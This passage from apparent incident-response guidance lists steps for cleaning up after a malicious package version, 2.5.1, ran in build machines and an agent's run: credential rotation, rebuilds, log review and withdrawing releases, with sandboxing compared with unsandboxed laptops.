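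1. Use the package server's logs, lockfiles and pipeline records to find every machine that installed 2.5.1. Disconnect those machines and stop using them for builds.
2. From a clean machine, revoke and replace every credential the infected machines could reach. Trent advises doing this before a detailed investigation, and warns that attackers kept access in earlier incidents because victims missed some credentials.
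3. Block 2.5.1 on the package server and remove it from lockfiles and caches, so that a rebuild doesn't install it again.
4. Rebuild the machines from an image made before the attack. Don't put the new credentials on them until this is done.
5. Search the cloud provider's logs for the whole period when the package was present. Warning signs include new roles, unusual listing of resources and large numbers of reads from storage. The firewall, API proxy and MCP gateway logs can help reconstruct what happened during the agent's run.
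6. Review everything that left the affected jobs, including pull requests, stored agent instructions and published releases. Withdraw any release that contains 2.5.1 and warn its users.

The amount of cleanup depends heavily on where the code ran. If it ran on a developer's laptop with no sandbox, the team may have to replace personal SSH keys, cloud credentials and publishing tokens, and rebuild the computer. If it stayed inside a disposable microVM, the team can delete the machine and revoke the few credentials it held, but must also check what the malicious code did through any credentials kept in an outside proxy.
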